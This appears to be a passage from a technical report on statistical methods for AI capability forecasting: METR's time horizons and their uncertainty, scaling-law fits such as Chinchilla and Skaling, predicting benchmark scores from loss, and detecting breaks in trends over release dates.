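Adding tasks would help much more than running more attempts at the same tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent and the common-slope curve were right, an AI model would get the same result in every attempt on about 60 percent of tasks. The actual figure was 83 percent, so after one or two attempts at a task, evaluators usually learn little from further attempts.

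The bootstrap only resamples tasks in the suite, so the interval leaves out uncertainty about kinds of work the suite doesn't cover. That uncertainty could matter far more than the choice of curve, depending on what people use the time horizon for. When METR applied its method to visual computer use, it found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than on its software tasks.

Barry notes that reasonable changes to the analysis generally leave the estimate inside METR's interval, but an interval from 5 to 66 hours would contain almost any plausible alternative. The choice of analysis still matters, because an evaluator who chose after seeing the results could have reported anything from 7 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and given a respectable reason for the figure.

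### How long the tasks really take

METR fits its curve as if each task's human time were exact, although people's times vary a lot. Barry estimated that 80 percent of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. Averaging four successful attempts would narrow that to a factor of about 1.65. When METR has no human times, it uses estimates, for which the factor is about four. Most of the longest tasks depend on such estimates.

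This noise probably makes the longest tasks look longer than they are. If several tasks truly take eight hours, METR may overestimate one and list it at 20 hours, and an AI model that solves it then gets credit for a 20-hour task. Similarly, a task that takes four hours may be listed at one hour, and failures on it make the AI model look unreliable on short tasks. Noise therefore tends to raise the 50% horizon of the strongest AI models and lower 80% horizons generally.

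As a first check, Barry capped every task's length at eight hours. Recent 50% horizons fell by 10 to 15 percent, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few tasks with wildly overestimated lengths can't explain all of the long horizons.

He also used a method called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). He added artificial noise to the task lengths, refitted the curve to 200 noisy data sets at each noise level, and measured how the horizon changed as the noise increased. He then extended this trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. Under the trend for METR's usual curve, doubling the variance of the noise on a logarithmic scale would multiply Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by about 1.57. Dividing the horizon by that factor gives an estimate without noise of 7 hours 38 minutes.

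The table shows 50% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6. The two adjusted columns are Barry's, and the approximate figures in the first column are calculated from the percentage changes he reports.

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, adjusted for noise | Private tasks, adjusted for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's, with separate slopes | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| The same, with a 99.5% ceiling | about 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
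| Common slope | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull | about 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

Before the adjustment, the highest time horizon estimate is 44 percent above the lowest, and afterwards it is 15 percent above. Much of the disagreement between the curves seems to come from how they respond to noisy task lengths, with the common-slope curve responding least. Leaving out the public tasks still changes the estimate by around two hours under every curve.

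However, the adjusted figures are very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the middle 95 percent of the simulated horizons ranged from no change to a 150 percent increase. Reversing that range gives a reduction of between zero and 60 percent. SIMEX also depends on extrapolation, because nobody can remove the real noise and observe the result. Barry is least certain about this part of the analysis.

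*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a later analysis, found that AI models' horizons rose by 28 to 47 percent when estimates of task length included people who had attempted a task and failed. If one person finishes in three hours and another gives up after six, counting only the success gives a length of three hours, although a typical person would probably need longer. METR had left out the failures because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length. Both choices are reasonable, and the right one depends on why each person stopped.

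ErnestScribbler also found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the horizons' intervals by only 14 percent. Errors that all go in the same direction matter more: if every human time were too long or too short by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. AI wrote almost all of the post's code, so the exact figures need checking, but the basic point is sound because shared errors don't partly cancel across the 228 tasks as independent errors do.

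### Two meanings of 80 percent success

An AI model with a two-hour horizon can have a better than even chance at some two-hour tasks and a worse chance at others. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

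"80 percent success on one-hour tasks" can therefore mean that the AI model has an 80 percent chance of completing a one-hour task of average difficulty for its length, or that it has an 80 percent chance of completing a one-hour task picked at random, which might be unusually hard.

Suppose an AI model has an 80 percent chance of completing a typical one-hour task, or odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that a third of one-hour tasks are typical, a third are easier and multiply the odds by 16, and a third are harder and divide them by 16. The model's chances are then 80, 98.5 and 20 percent respectively, which average to 66 percent for a random one-hour task. The harder tasks lower the average much more than the easier ones can raise it. The model would need shorter tasks to reach 80 percent on random ones, so its 80% horizon is shorter under the second meaning.

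The headline horizon, set at 50 percent, is the same under either meaning as long as the spread of difficulty is roughly symmetrical. If the AI model's odds on a typical task are even, its chances on the three kinds of task are 50, 94 and 6 percent, which average to 50.

A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data in February 2026 started a dispute about whether METR's time horizons describe tasks of typical difficulty for their length or tasks picked at random. It estimated that tasks of the same human length vary so much in difficulty for AI models that a one-standard-deviation increase is equivalent to making a task 4.7 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it put the 80% horizon at about 21 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones. METR had originally reported about 15 minutes. The reanalysis concluded that METR's figure was roughly the typical-task horizon, and that the random-task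 horizon, which people need in practice, was less than a tenth as long.

A METR researcher replied that the published figure is closer to the random-task meaning. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, including the unusually hard ones, and never estimates what a typical task of a given length would be. Many failures on hard one-hour tasks therefore lower the curve at one hour. The reanalysis author accepted that METR's method does not target typical tasks, but doubted that it properly measures the random-task horizon either, because it does not explicitly average over the spread in difficulty.

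A statistician who works with METR agreed that the random-task meaning is the right one. His Bayesian analysis averaged over the spread, but its 80% horizons for leading AI models were about twice as long as METR's, not a tenth as long. He suggested that the reanalysis had made the spread too large by treating rough estimates of human time like measured times, so that errors in the estimates would look like differences in difficulty. This seems plausible given how noisy the estimates are, but nobody has yet shown that it explains the whole gap.

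Nguyen and Fithian avoid the ambiguity by basing the horizon on the average success rate across tasks of a given length, which is the random-task meaning. Their most detailed statistical model gives each task its own difficulty, then averages over the spread of difficulties to calculate the horizon. The two meanings define different quantities to estimate, so a plan that mentions only "the 80% horizon" leaves one of its main decisions open.

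### What a plan could have fixed

METR could have settled several of these choices before it tested Claude Opus 4.6. A plan could have given the full formula the software maximises, including any penalty, and specified whether public tasks count, how to treat failed human attempts, and which meaning of 80 percent applies. METR could also have used results from earlier AI models to help choose between separate slopes and a common one.

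A plan can also specify how to adjust for noisy task lengths, but it can't supply the missing human times. For that, METR would need more people to complete the long tasks, and would have to record why others gave up. ErnestScribbler points out that if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look too short compared with the easier ones. Checking for this possible bias would require more data from METR.

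Narrower intervals require more task families. An interval's width on a logarithmic scale usually shrinks with the square root of the number of independent units, so cutting the error from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.4 would take about four times as many families, or roughly 320 instead of 80. Even that would barely narrow the interval for an AI model near the upper limit of the suite's difficulty, unless many of the new tasks were too hard for it. Measuring a horizon at high reliability is even more demanding. METR estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

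On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with appendices on estimating task difficulty, human baselines and diagnostics for time horizons. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

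Longer tasks should help locate the horizons of the strongest AI models, but they may need a different curve. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may not keep rising with human time in the same way beyond 30 hours, and that checks based on METR's original formula would not detect a change. An analysis plan for a longer suite could use a shared spline as the main curve and fall back to the common-slope formula if the suite has fewer than a set number of long-task families.

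## Predicting large AI models from small ones

Before an expensive training run, developers usually train a series of smaller AI models, called a scaling ladder, and fit a curve to predict how the large one will perform. The forecast lies entirely outside the data, often by a factor of 100 or more in compute. The choice of curve therefore matters even more than it does for METR's longest horizons, which lie near the edge of the range its tasks cover.

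Researchers call these curves scaling laws and usually fit them to loss. An AI model's loss is the average of −log p over text it has not seen, where p is the probability it gave to each word or word fragment that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Text is never fully predictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, no matter how large the model is.

### A floor that small AI models barely reveal

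Suppose three AI models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute have losses of 2.000, 1.501 and 1.251. These losses follow 1 + C^(−0.30), where C is compute. The loss has a floor of 1, and each tenfold increase in compute about halves the loss above that floor. An analyst who leaves out the floor and fits a straight line on logarithmic axes gets 1.965 × C^(−0.102).

| Compute | True loss | Curve without a floor | Error |
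|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 1.965 | −2% |
| 10 | 1.501 | 1.554 | +4% |
| 100 | 1.251 | 1.229 | −2% |
| 10,000 | 1.063 | 0.769 | −28% |

The curve without a floor fits all three results within 4 percent, but it falls below the true floor at about 760 units of compute. The error is larger when the analyst uses the curve to estimate the compute needed for a given loss. Reaching a loss of 1.05 takes about 21,700 units, but the curve predicts about 470.

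The fit is too low at both ends and too high in the middle, but a few percent of noise would hide this pattern. The problem is clearer when the largest AI model is held out. A power law through the first two losses predicts 1.127 for the third, which is 10 percent too low.

Adding a floor gives the right formula but makes the forecast sensitive to small measurement errors. If the analyst measured the middle loss 1 percent too low, the fitted floor would be 1.05. If the analyst measured it 1 percent too high, the floor would be 0.93. The forecast losses at 10,000 units of compute would be 1.09 and 1.03, which are close enough for many purposes. But the estimated compute needed to reach a loss of 1.10 would be about 6,900 units in the first case and 1,100 in the second.

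Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, note that a single power law describes only a middle stretch, between an early plateau and the floor. They also explain why uncertainty about the exponent matters more as the forecast moves further from the pilot runs. If the floor is known and the logarithm of each loss above it has an independent error of size σ, the standard error of the fitted line is

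σ × √( 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² )

where n is the number of pilot runs, x is the logarithm of compute and x̄ is its average over those runs. In the example, this is 0.91σ at the largest pilot and 2.2σ at 100 times its compute. Estimating the floor adds more uncertainty.

### Narrow intervals and ambiguous fits

The most widely used scaling law comes from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, known for its AI model Chinchilla:

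loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the AI model, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and E is the floor. Developers use the formula to divide a compute budget, C, between a larger AI model and more data. The best N grows in proportion to C^a, where a = β/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for a.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found this interval implausibly narrow. Their own 80% interval was about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times the width of the original. They calculated that the original precision would have required more than half a million training runs, instead of about 240. They traced the problem to software that stopped searching too early in each bootstrap sample, which left the estimates close to their starting values.

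*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports that the original authors acknowledged the point. It recovered the data from the published figure and got an interval about 0.045 wide. It could reproduce the original narrow interval by starting every bootstrap fit from the fit to the full data, a common shortcut. Its central estimate of about 0.50 still supports Chinchilla's main finding that AI model size and training data should grow together. A plan can prevent this mistake by requiring every bootstrap fit to start afresh from several points.

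Even a careful search can settle on one of many sets of parameter values that fit the data equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published scaling ladders in the usual way, searching from a grid of starting values and keeping the best result. They then looked for other parameter values that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute in the ladder, the most and least optimistic of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder, in their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss.

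Some of this spread came from poor searching, since the usual method left the fitting error 2 to 180 percent above its minimum. Better searching would not remove all of the spread, because two fits within 1 percent of the minimum still differed by a factor of about 75 in a simulated ladder.

Mlodozeniec and Frei propose a search that divides the possible parameter values into boxes and calculates the lowest fitting error each box could contain. It discards boxes that cannot hold a near-best fit and subdivides the rest. The search produces a guaranteed range of forecasts from all fits within a chosen tolerance of the best. This range is not a confidence interval, because a tolerance of 1 percent doesn't determine how often the range will contain the true loss. The range also covers only one formula. Evaluators could still use it to check whether their data support a forecast at all, if they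 fix the tolerance beforehand.

### Formulas with breaks and interactions

The broken power law of 2022 lets a curve change slope, and analysts usually choose the number of breaks by cross-validation. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* compared it with simpler formulas by hiding the far end of each curve and testing how well each formula predicted it. On 72 image-classification curves, the broken law's typical error was about 4 percent, versus 8 percent for a power law with a floor. The simpler formula did better on 192 curves from language models, with an error of about 5 percent versus 10 percent for the broken law (after excluding a few failed fits). A flexible formula can mistake noise for a bend in the curve and extend that bend into the forecast.

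*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended the broken law to several inputs at once, such as AI model size, the amount of data and the number of training steps. Its formula extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. On the loss data from the Chinchilla study, its typical error was 0.4 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for the Chinchilla formula.

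The comparison was narrower than it appears from those counts. Two formulas from other researchers never came first, and whenever the new formula didn't come first, a simplified version of it did. The results are good evidence that the added structure helps within this family of formulas, but weaker evidence that no other family would do as well.

Caballero and colleagues also tested how far ahead they could predict a break. They trained small networks on a puzzle in which nothing visibly improves for the first few hundred steps. They could predict the later improvement by averaging more than 100 runs for each point. They then simulated results without noise and found that a forecast past a break is accurate only if some of the fitted points are close enough to the break. More runs at the same small scales would therefore not reveal a distant break.

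Another weakness of the Chinchilla formula is that extra data reduces the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the AI model. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, remove this assumption with one more parameter, k:

loss = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. They fitted both formulas to two grids of training runs, Farseer (404 runs from an earlier study) and their own SK-Grid (134 runs). They held out the largest AI models, the runs with the most data, and a few runs beyond the grid in both model size and data. The table gives the average error in percent.

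| Held-out runs | Farseer: Chinchilla | Farseer: Skaling | SK-Grid: Chinchilla | SK-Grid: Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the fitted range | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Larger AI models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More data | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Beyond both | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

Inside the range, the Chinchilla formula explained more than 99 percent of the variation on both grids, so the usual measure of fit did not reveal its errors at the edges. Skaling did better throughout, but on Farseer its advantage almost disappeared in the hardest test. The tests beyond both limits used only seven runs on Farseer and three on SK-Grid. A nine-parameter formula was less accurate than Skaling in most comparisons, so extra parameters alone don't explain Skaling's advantage.

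On Farseer, the fitted loss floor is 0.45 with the Chinchilla formula and 0.03 with Skaling. Videau and colleagues don't conclude from the lower value that loss can fall almost to zero. A k below 1 makes the falling part of the curve flatten more slowly, so that part can fit the data with most of the floor removed. None of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data don't determine the floor, much as in the three-point example.

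Evaluators may not need a formula for size and data together if the developer keeps a fixed ratio of data to parameters, because a power law with a floor can then describe loss. Videau and colleagues held out the eight runs that used the most compute at each of 14 such ratios. Fitting a separate power law for each ratio gave an average error of 0.99 percent on the held-out runs, compared with 0.60 percent for Skaling and 2.34 percent for Chinchilla. The power law is a reasonable main candidate for a plan that forecasts only one fixed recipe.

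### A network trained on simulated curves

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* trains a neural network on 1.6 million artificial scaling curves. The later part of each curve is hidden, and the network learns to assign high probability to the hidden points. Given the start of a real curve, the trained network returns a distribution of possible continuations without fitting a formula to the curve.

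The artificial curves measure error or loss, so a falling curve means improvement. Some fall smoothly, some fall with one to three breaks, and some fall, rise and fall again. The table shows the typical errors, in percent, of the network and three formulas on real curves. The broken law is the 2022 version, and the flat-start curve begins level and then falls as a power law.

| Real curves | Network | Broken law | Flat-start curve | Power law with a floor |
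|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 2.8 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 8.2 |
| Language tasks | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Large language-model collection | 2.7 | 10.0 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Curves that fall, rise and fall | 3.4 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 11.4 |

The network performed best on average, but not on every set of tasks. On curves from the BIG-Bench collection of language tasks, its error was 2.0 percent, compared with 0.9 percent for a simple three-parameter curve. The paper suggests that preparing the network for complicated curves may make it less accurate when the real ones are simple.

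The network's probabilities were better calibrated than those of most competing methods but still unreliable. The paper reports the average squared gap between the confidence level of a predicted range and how often the truth falls within that range. The square root of that average gives a typical gap of 23 to 34 percentage points across the four collections. Some of that gap may be noise, since many curves have few points.

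When the researchers hid the later part of a curve with several falling segments, they always cut it within the last segment. The network therefore never had to predict a new break after a steady fall, and it learned to predict that a steady fall would continue. They chose this deliberately because almost anything could follow such a fall, and allowing for every possibility would make the forecasts too vague. They also adjusted the artificial curves by eye to resemble real ones from several fields.

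These choices are sensible for forecasting typical curves, but an evaluator worried about a sudden gain in a dangerous capability needs to know the chance of a new break, which the network's distribution largely leaves out. A plan that uses such a network should commit to one trained version and describe which continuations the artificial curves exclude.

### From loss to benchmark scores

A forecast of loss doesn't directly give a benchmark score. Developers often use two curves, one from compute to loss and another from loss to score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a typical form for the second:

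score = a × exp(c × x) + b

Here x measures how badly the AI model predicts a chosen validation text, and a, b and c are fitted. The score is a linear function of exp(c × x).

Continuing the earlier example, suppose the second curve is S-shaped and a four-option test has a score of

0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(20 × (loss − 1.10)))

The three small AI models score 25.0, 25.0 and 28.5 percent, while the one with 10,000 units of compute scores 76 percent. The three small scores are not enough to locate the steep part of this curve. Even if evaluators knew the second curve exactly, the 1 percent errors in the middle loss would move the forecast score to as low as 65 percent or as high as 86 percent, because small errors in loss become large errors in score wherever that curve is steep.

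The scoring rule can create an apparent threshold. If a task needs ten correct steps and the AI model gets each one right with probability p, the model's success rate is p^10. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 lifts success from 0.6 percent to 11 percent, and raising it to 0.95 lifts success to 60 percent. Scoring each step separately would show steady progress. Lourie and colleagues note that changing the measure removes some sudden jumps but not others. A decision may still depend on success at the whole task.

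Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often the second curve works. Only 18, or 39 percent, showed smooth, predictable improvement. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend. The 39 percent figure applies only to that study's AI models and tasks, but it is a good reason not to assume in a plan that the second curve will hold.

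The trend also depended on the set-up. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found clearly different trends on three. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one study and improved cleanly in the other, and the studies used different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, one study showed no trend because its AI models covered too narrow a range of loss. In another comparison, changing the text used to measure loss changed which training data looked better for a question-answering task. A plan therefore has to specify the validation text and the exact test format.

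Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, registered predictions for later AI models. They reduced an AI model's results on many benchmarks to a few capability measures, then used those measures instead of size in a scaling curve for a new task. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argued that the main capability measure was largely a stand-in for size. Kearns's alternative lets size influence capabilities and allows for measurement error in each benchmark. It predicted scores on left-out benchmarks more accurately, though that is a different test from predicting a larger AI model's scores.

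### Using hints when small AI models score near zero

Van Adrichem and colleagues address the problem of uninformative low scores by making the benchmark easier in small steps. They give the AI model part of a worked solution, either the opening or a version with some of the words hidden. A third method lets a stronger AI model influence each word of the answer. More help raises the scores of small AI models above zero, and the researchers fit one curve to compute and help together:

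score = max( F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃) )

Here C is the logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is the standard S-shaped function, which rises from 0 to 1. L and A are the lower and upper limits of the scaled curve, and F is the score at which small AI models stay flat. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

Their best test used Delphi, a series of openly available AI models of increasing size, on school-level maths problems. Models trained with less than 10^22 operations scored at most 2 percent without help. The third method used only models trained with at most 10^20 operations, and predicted the score of a model trained with 10^23 to within 3 points of the actual 25.9 percent. An ordinary S-shaped curve gave a prediction 13 points too low, and was still 12 points too low after the researchers added models trained with up to 10^22 operations.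 Across all their model families and benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 to 4.3 points.

Repeated training runs made the predictions much more accurate. The average error across cut-offs was 3.3 points when most of the pilot scores were averages over three AI models trained with different random seeds, and 10.2 points with one seed at each scale.

This is impressive over a thousandfold range, but Delphi was the only true scaling ladder in the study. Van Adrichem and colleagues also chose their formula after examining the scores of the large AI models they went on to forecast, although they held those scores out when fitting the parameters. A stronger test would fix the formula now and apply it to the next ladder. The method also needs worked solutions, and the version that did best on Delphi needs a suitable stronger AI model.

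### What to hold out and when to refuse

As with forecasts over time, evaluators should test each curve as far ahead as they plan to forecast. Suppose they have pilot models trained with 10^18 to 10^22 operations and want to predict an AI model with 100 times the compute of the largest pilot. They could fit every curve to the pilots up to 10^20 operations and predict the scores at 10^22. They should hold out every seed at 10^22, and if both model size and training data will grow, they should test extrapolation in both at once.

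This test requires more scales than many evaluators might plan for. A power law with a floor has three parameters, so the fitted part needs at least four scales. The three-point example can't support such a test. If the evaluators use a second curve to convert loss to score, they should test the final score that the two curves predict together, because testing each curve separately would hide how their errors combine.

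The plan also needs a tolerance for forecast error, such as 5 percent of loss or 5 percentage points of score. If a curve's error at 10^22 is within the tolerance, the evaluators can refit that curve to all the pilots and forecast up to 10^24. They shouldn't extrapolate further than they tested. The trend could still break between 10^22 and 10^24, so they should state that the forecast assumes no new break. They should then lock the forecast before the large training run finishes.

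Evaluators can write the conditions for refusing a forecast into the plan:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| All pilots score at the guessing level | Give no score forecast, unless a registered method such as hints has passed a held-out test |
| Every curve misses the held-out pilots by more than the tolerance | Report the pilot results without extrapolating |
| Adequate curves, or equally good fits of one curve, fall on both sides of the decision threshold | Report the full range and give no single forecast |
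| The large AI model will use a new architecture, training data or method of fine-tuning | Wait for pilots that use the new recipe |

A refusal to predict is not evidence that the large AI model will lack a capability. The most useful response is often to run another pilot, with an AI model sized between the existing pilots and the target. In the invented benchmark, an AI model with 1,000 units of compute would score about 53 percent, revealing a rise that was barely visible in the scores of the three smaller ones.

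## Fitting trends across release dates

Evaluators who plot capability against release date have to use the AI models that companies released, on the dates the companies chose, whereas a developer building a scaling ladder chooses which model sizes to train.

METR's trend is a simple example. After estimating each AI model's 50% time horizon, h, METR fits a straight line to its logarithm:

log₂ h = a + b × t

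Here t is the release date and b is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b days. A straight line on this scale means the horizon itself grows exponentially.

### Why the shape is hard to identify

Suppose the longest horizons in three successive years are 1, 4 and 16 hours, and each measurement has a standard error of half a doubling. The 95% interval then extends by a factor of about two each way, as METR's often do. A straight line through the logarithms forecasts 256 hours two years after the last measurement. So does a quadratic, because these points lie exactly on a line. But the forecast's standard error is 1.1 doublings with the line and 5.2 with the quadratic, which are factors of about 2 and 37 in hours.

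More AI models would help, but only a few are at the frontier at any time. METR's January 2026 trend included 11 AI models that were state of the art, and a similar analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI included 17. These data points also carry less information than the same number of independent measurements. The AI models attempt many of the same tasks, so an odd batch of tasks can shift several estimates together. Successive releases from one company also often share methods and training data.

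Keeping only AI models that set a record also favors lucky scores. If five equally capable AI models each have a score with a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points above their true level on average. With two such models, it will be about 1.1 points above. Having more competitors can therefore look like a small gain in capability.

Companies decide how to divide their progress into releases. A company that spreads one advance over five small updates adds five points to the plot instead of one, which gives those months more influence on the fitted line.

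### The window

Evaluators must also choose how far back to fit the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three windows, on both the original and enlarged task suites. The last column projects a 12-hour horizon, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6, one year forward using the enlarged suite's doubling time.

| Window | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Horizon after a year |
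|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 43 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 83 hours |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 209 hours |

The first forecast is about one working week and the last is about five. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which would give a forecast of 58 to 128 hours after a year. The forecasts from the other two windows both fall outside that range, so the interval leaves out much of the uncertainty about where to start the fit.

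A long window of release dates includes more AI models, so each one affects the fitted trend less, but the forecast is misleading if the pace has changed. A short window adapts faster to a change but includes fewer models. Evaluators who start the window in 2024 because the plotted points seem to bend there have used the data to find a break, even if they then fit only a straight line.

Changing the tasks also changed the slope. On the new suite, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, which makes the line steeper. The trend since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it had not run on the new suite. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it attributes to having no rigid rule for selecting tasks.

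These doubling times also predate the regularisation correction of March 2026, so they are probably slightly too short.

### Four shapes for the same results

Moss, whose Bayesian reanalysis started the dispute over 80% horizons, also tested how well METR's results could determine the shape of the trend. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss replaced METR's two steps with one joint statistical model. An AI model's chance of success on a task is

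p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − d)))

where θ is the AI model's ability, d is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong AI models from weak ones. Difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, plus a random amount for each task. Ability follows a trend over release dates, plus a random amount for each AI model, since two released on the same day need not be equally capable. Estimating everything together carries the uncertainty about each AI model's ability into the trend.

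Moss tried four shapes for the trend in ability. The linear shape corresponds to METR's exponential growth in horizons. The quadratic can accelerate, the power law can accelerate or slow down, and the saturating curve levels off. The data ended with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The four shapes' leave-one-out predictive scores differed by at most about 6 points, but their forecasts differed widely on when the 50% horizon would reach two thresholds.

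| Shape | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear and quadratic forecasts are 10 months apart for the one-month threshold and 31 months apart for the 125-year threshold. Each forecast's interval assumes that its trend shape is correct, and Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats human times as exact.

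The power law favoured acceleration over slowing, so Moss concluded that, at least with that curve, the data did not support slower-than-exponential growth. But the saturating curve, which must eventually slow down, predicted the results about equally well. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimated date barely moved from the starting assumption, so the results provided almost no information about it.

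The close predictive scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Such scores usually come from leaving out one task result at a time. If these do, the AI model's other results already indicate most of its ability, whatever the trend. A bad trend then barely worsens the scores, because each AI model's random amount can make up the difference. Leaving out all the results of the latest AI models would be a much stronger test of the trend shapes.

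Thomas Kwa of METR objected that Moss had left out data going back to GPT-2 in 2019. He expected most of the alternative shapes to fit those early results badly, and guessed that the linear shape and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. Moss then refitted all four shapes to the old and new data combined. Their scores moved closer together, to within about 3 points, so the older data did not separate the shapes as Kwa had expected. With the older data included, the trend bends just before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none of the smooth curves followed that bend well. Moss still preferred to forecast from the newer data alone.

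Korenblit later added uncertainty in human times and fitted two straight segments. The slope rose from 0.41 before early 2024 to 3.14 afterward. Stacking gave the two-segment fit 64 percent of the weight against a single straight line, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win". Despite the large change in slope, the two fits predicted the results almost equally well.

### Searching for a break

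A trend with one break and no sudden jump has the formula

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

where τ is the date of the break and c is the change in slope. If evaluators name τ before seeing the data, they can test c with an ordinary regression. If they try many dates and keep the one that fits best, they need a higher critical value, as with the contrasts in MCP-Mod.

Counting τ as one more parameter doesn't fully correct for the search. A straight trend has no change in slope, so no value of τ is more correct than another, and the usual theory behind AIC's penalty doesn't apply. Evaluators can get a suitable critical value by simulation:

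1. Fit a straight line to the real data.
2. Simulate many data sets from that line, with the same release dates and a similar amount of noise.
3. Run the whole search on each one and record how much the best break improves the fit.
4. Accept the real break only if it improves the fit more than 95 percent of the simulated ones do.

If the real analysis uses only record-setting AI models, the simulation should pick out records in the same way.

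Ho and colleagues simulated AI models and benchmarks with no acceleration, searched for the best break in the trend, and reported an acceleration if the slope increased by more than a set factor. The false-positive rate averaged 38 percent and ranged from 14 to 54 percent, depending on the noise and the length of the data. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations, which then need other evidence.

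On real benchmark scores, the best-fitting break was in April 2024, and the slope after it was 1.95 times as steep as the slope before, just short of the twofold threshold.

### Epoch's break in April 2024

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same method to combine many benchmarks into one score. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch tried 5,000 break dates and kept the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. It then compared this fit with a single straight line, using a measure for which lower values are better.

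| Curve | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two segments | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The AIC difference corresponds to an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the break. With only 17 points, the small-sample version of AIC is more suitable, and it reduces the ratio to about 3.9. The lower ratio still favours the break, but it doesn't correct for the search.

If Epoch had chosen April 2024 beforehand, an ordinary regression test would put the probability of an improvement this large on a straight trend below 1 percent. Because Epoch searched for the date, the true probability is higher, and estimating how much higher would require a simulation like the one above.

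Epoch checked the result by resampling the data 2,000 times. The model with a break scored better than the single line in 90 percent of samples by AIC and about 80 percent by BIC. These percentages show how much the result depends on particular points, but they don't give the false-positive rate, because every sample comes from data that already contain the apparent break, whether or not noise produced it. Resampling 17 points also leaves only about 11 different ones on average, and the AIC calculation treats the repeats as new data.

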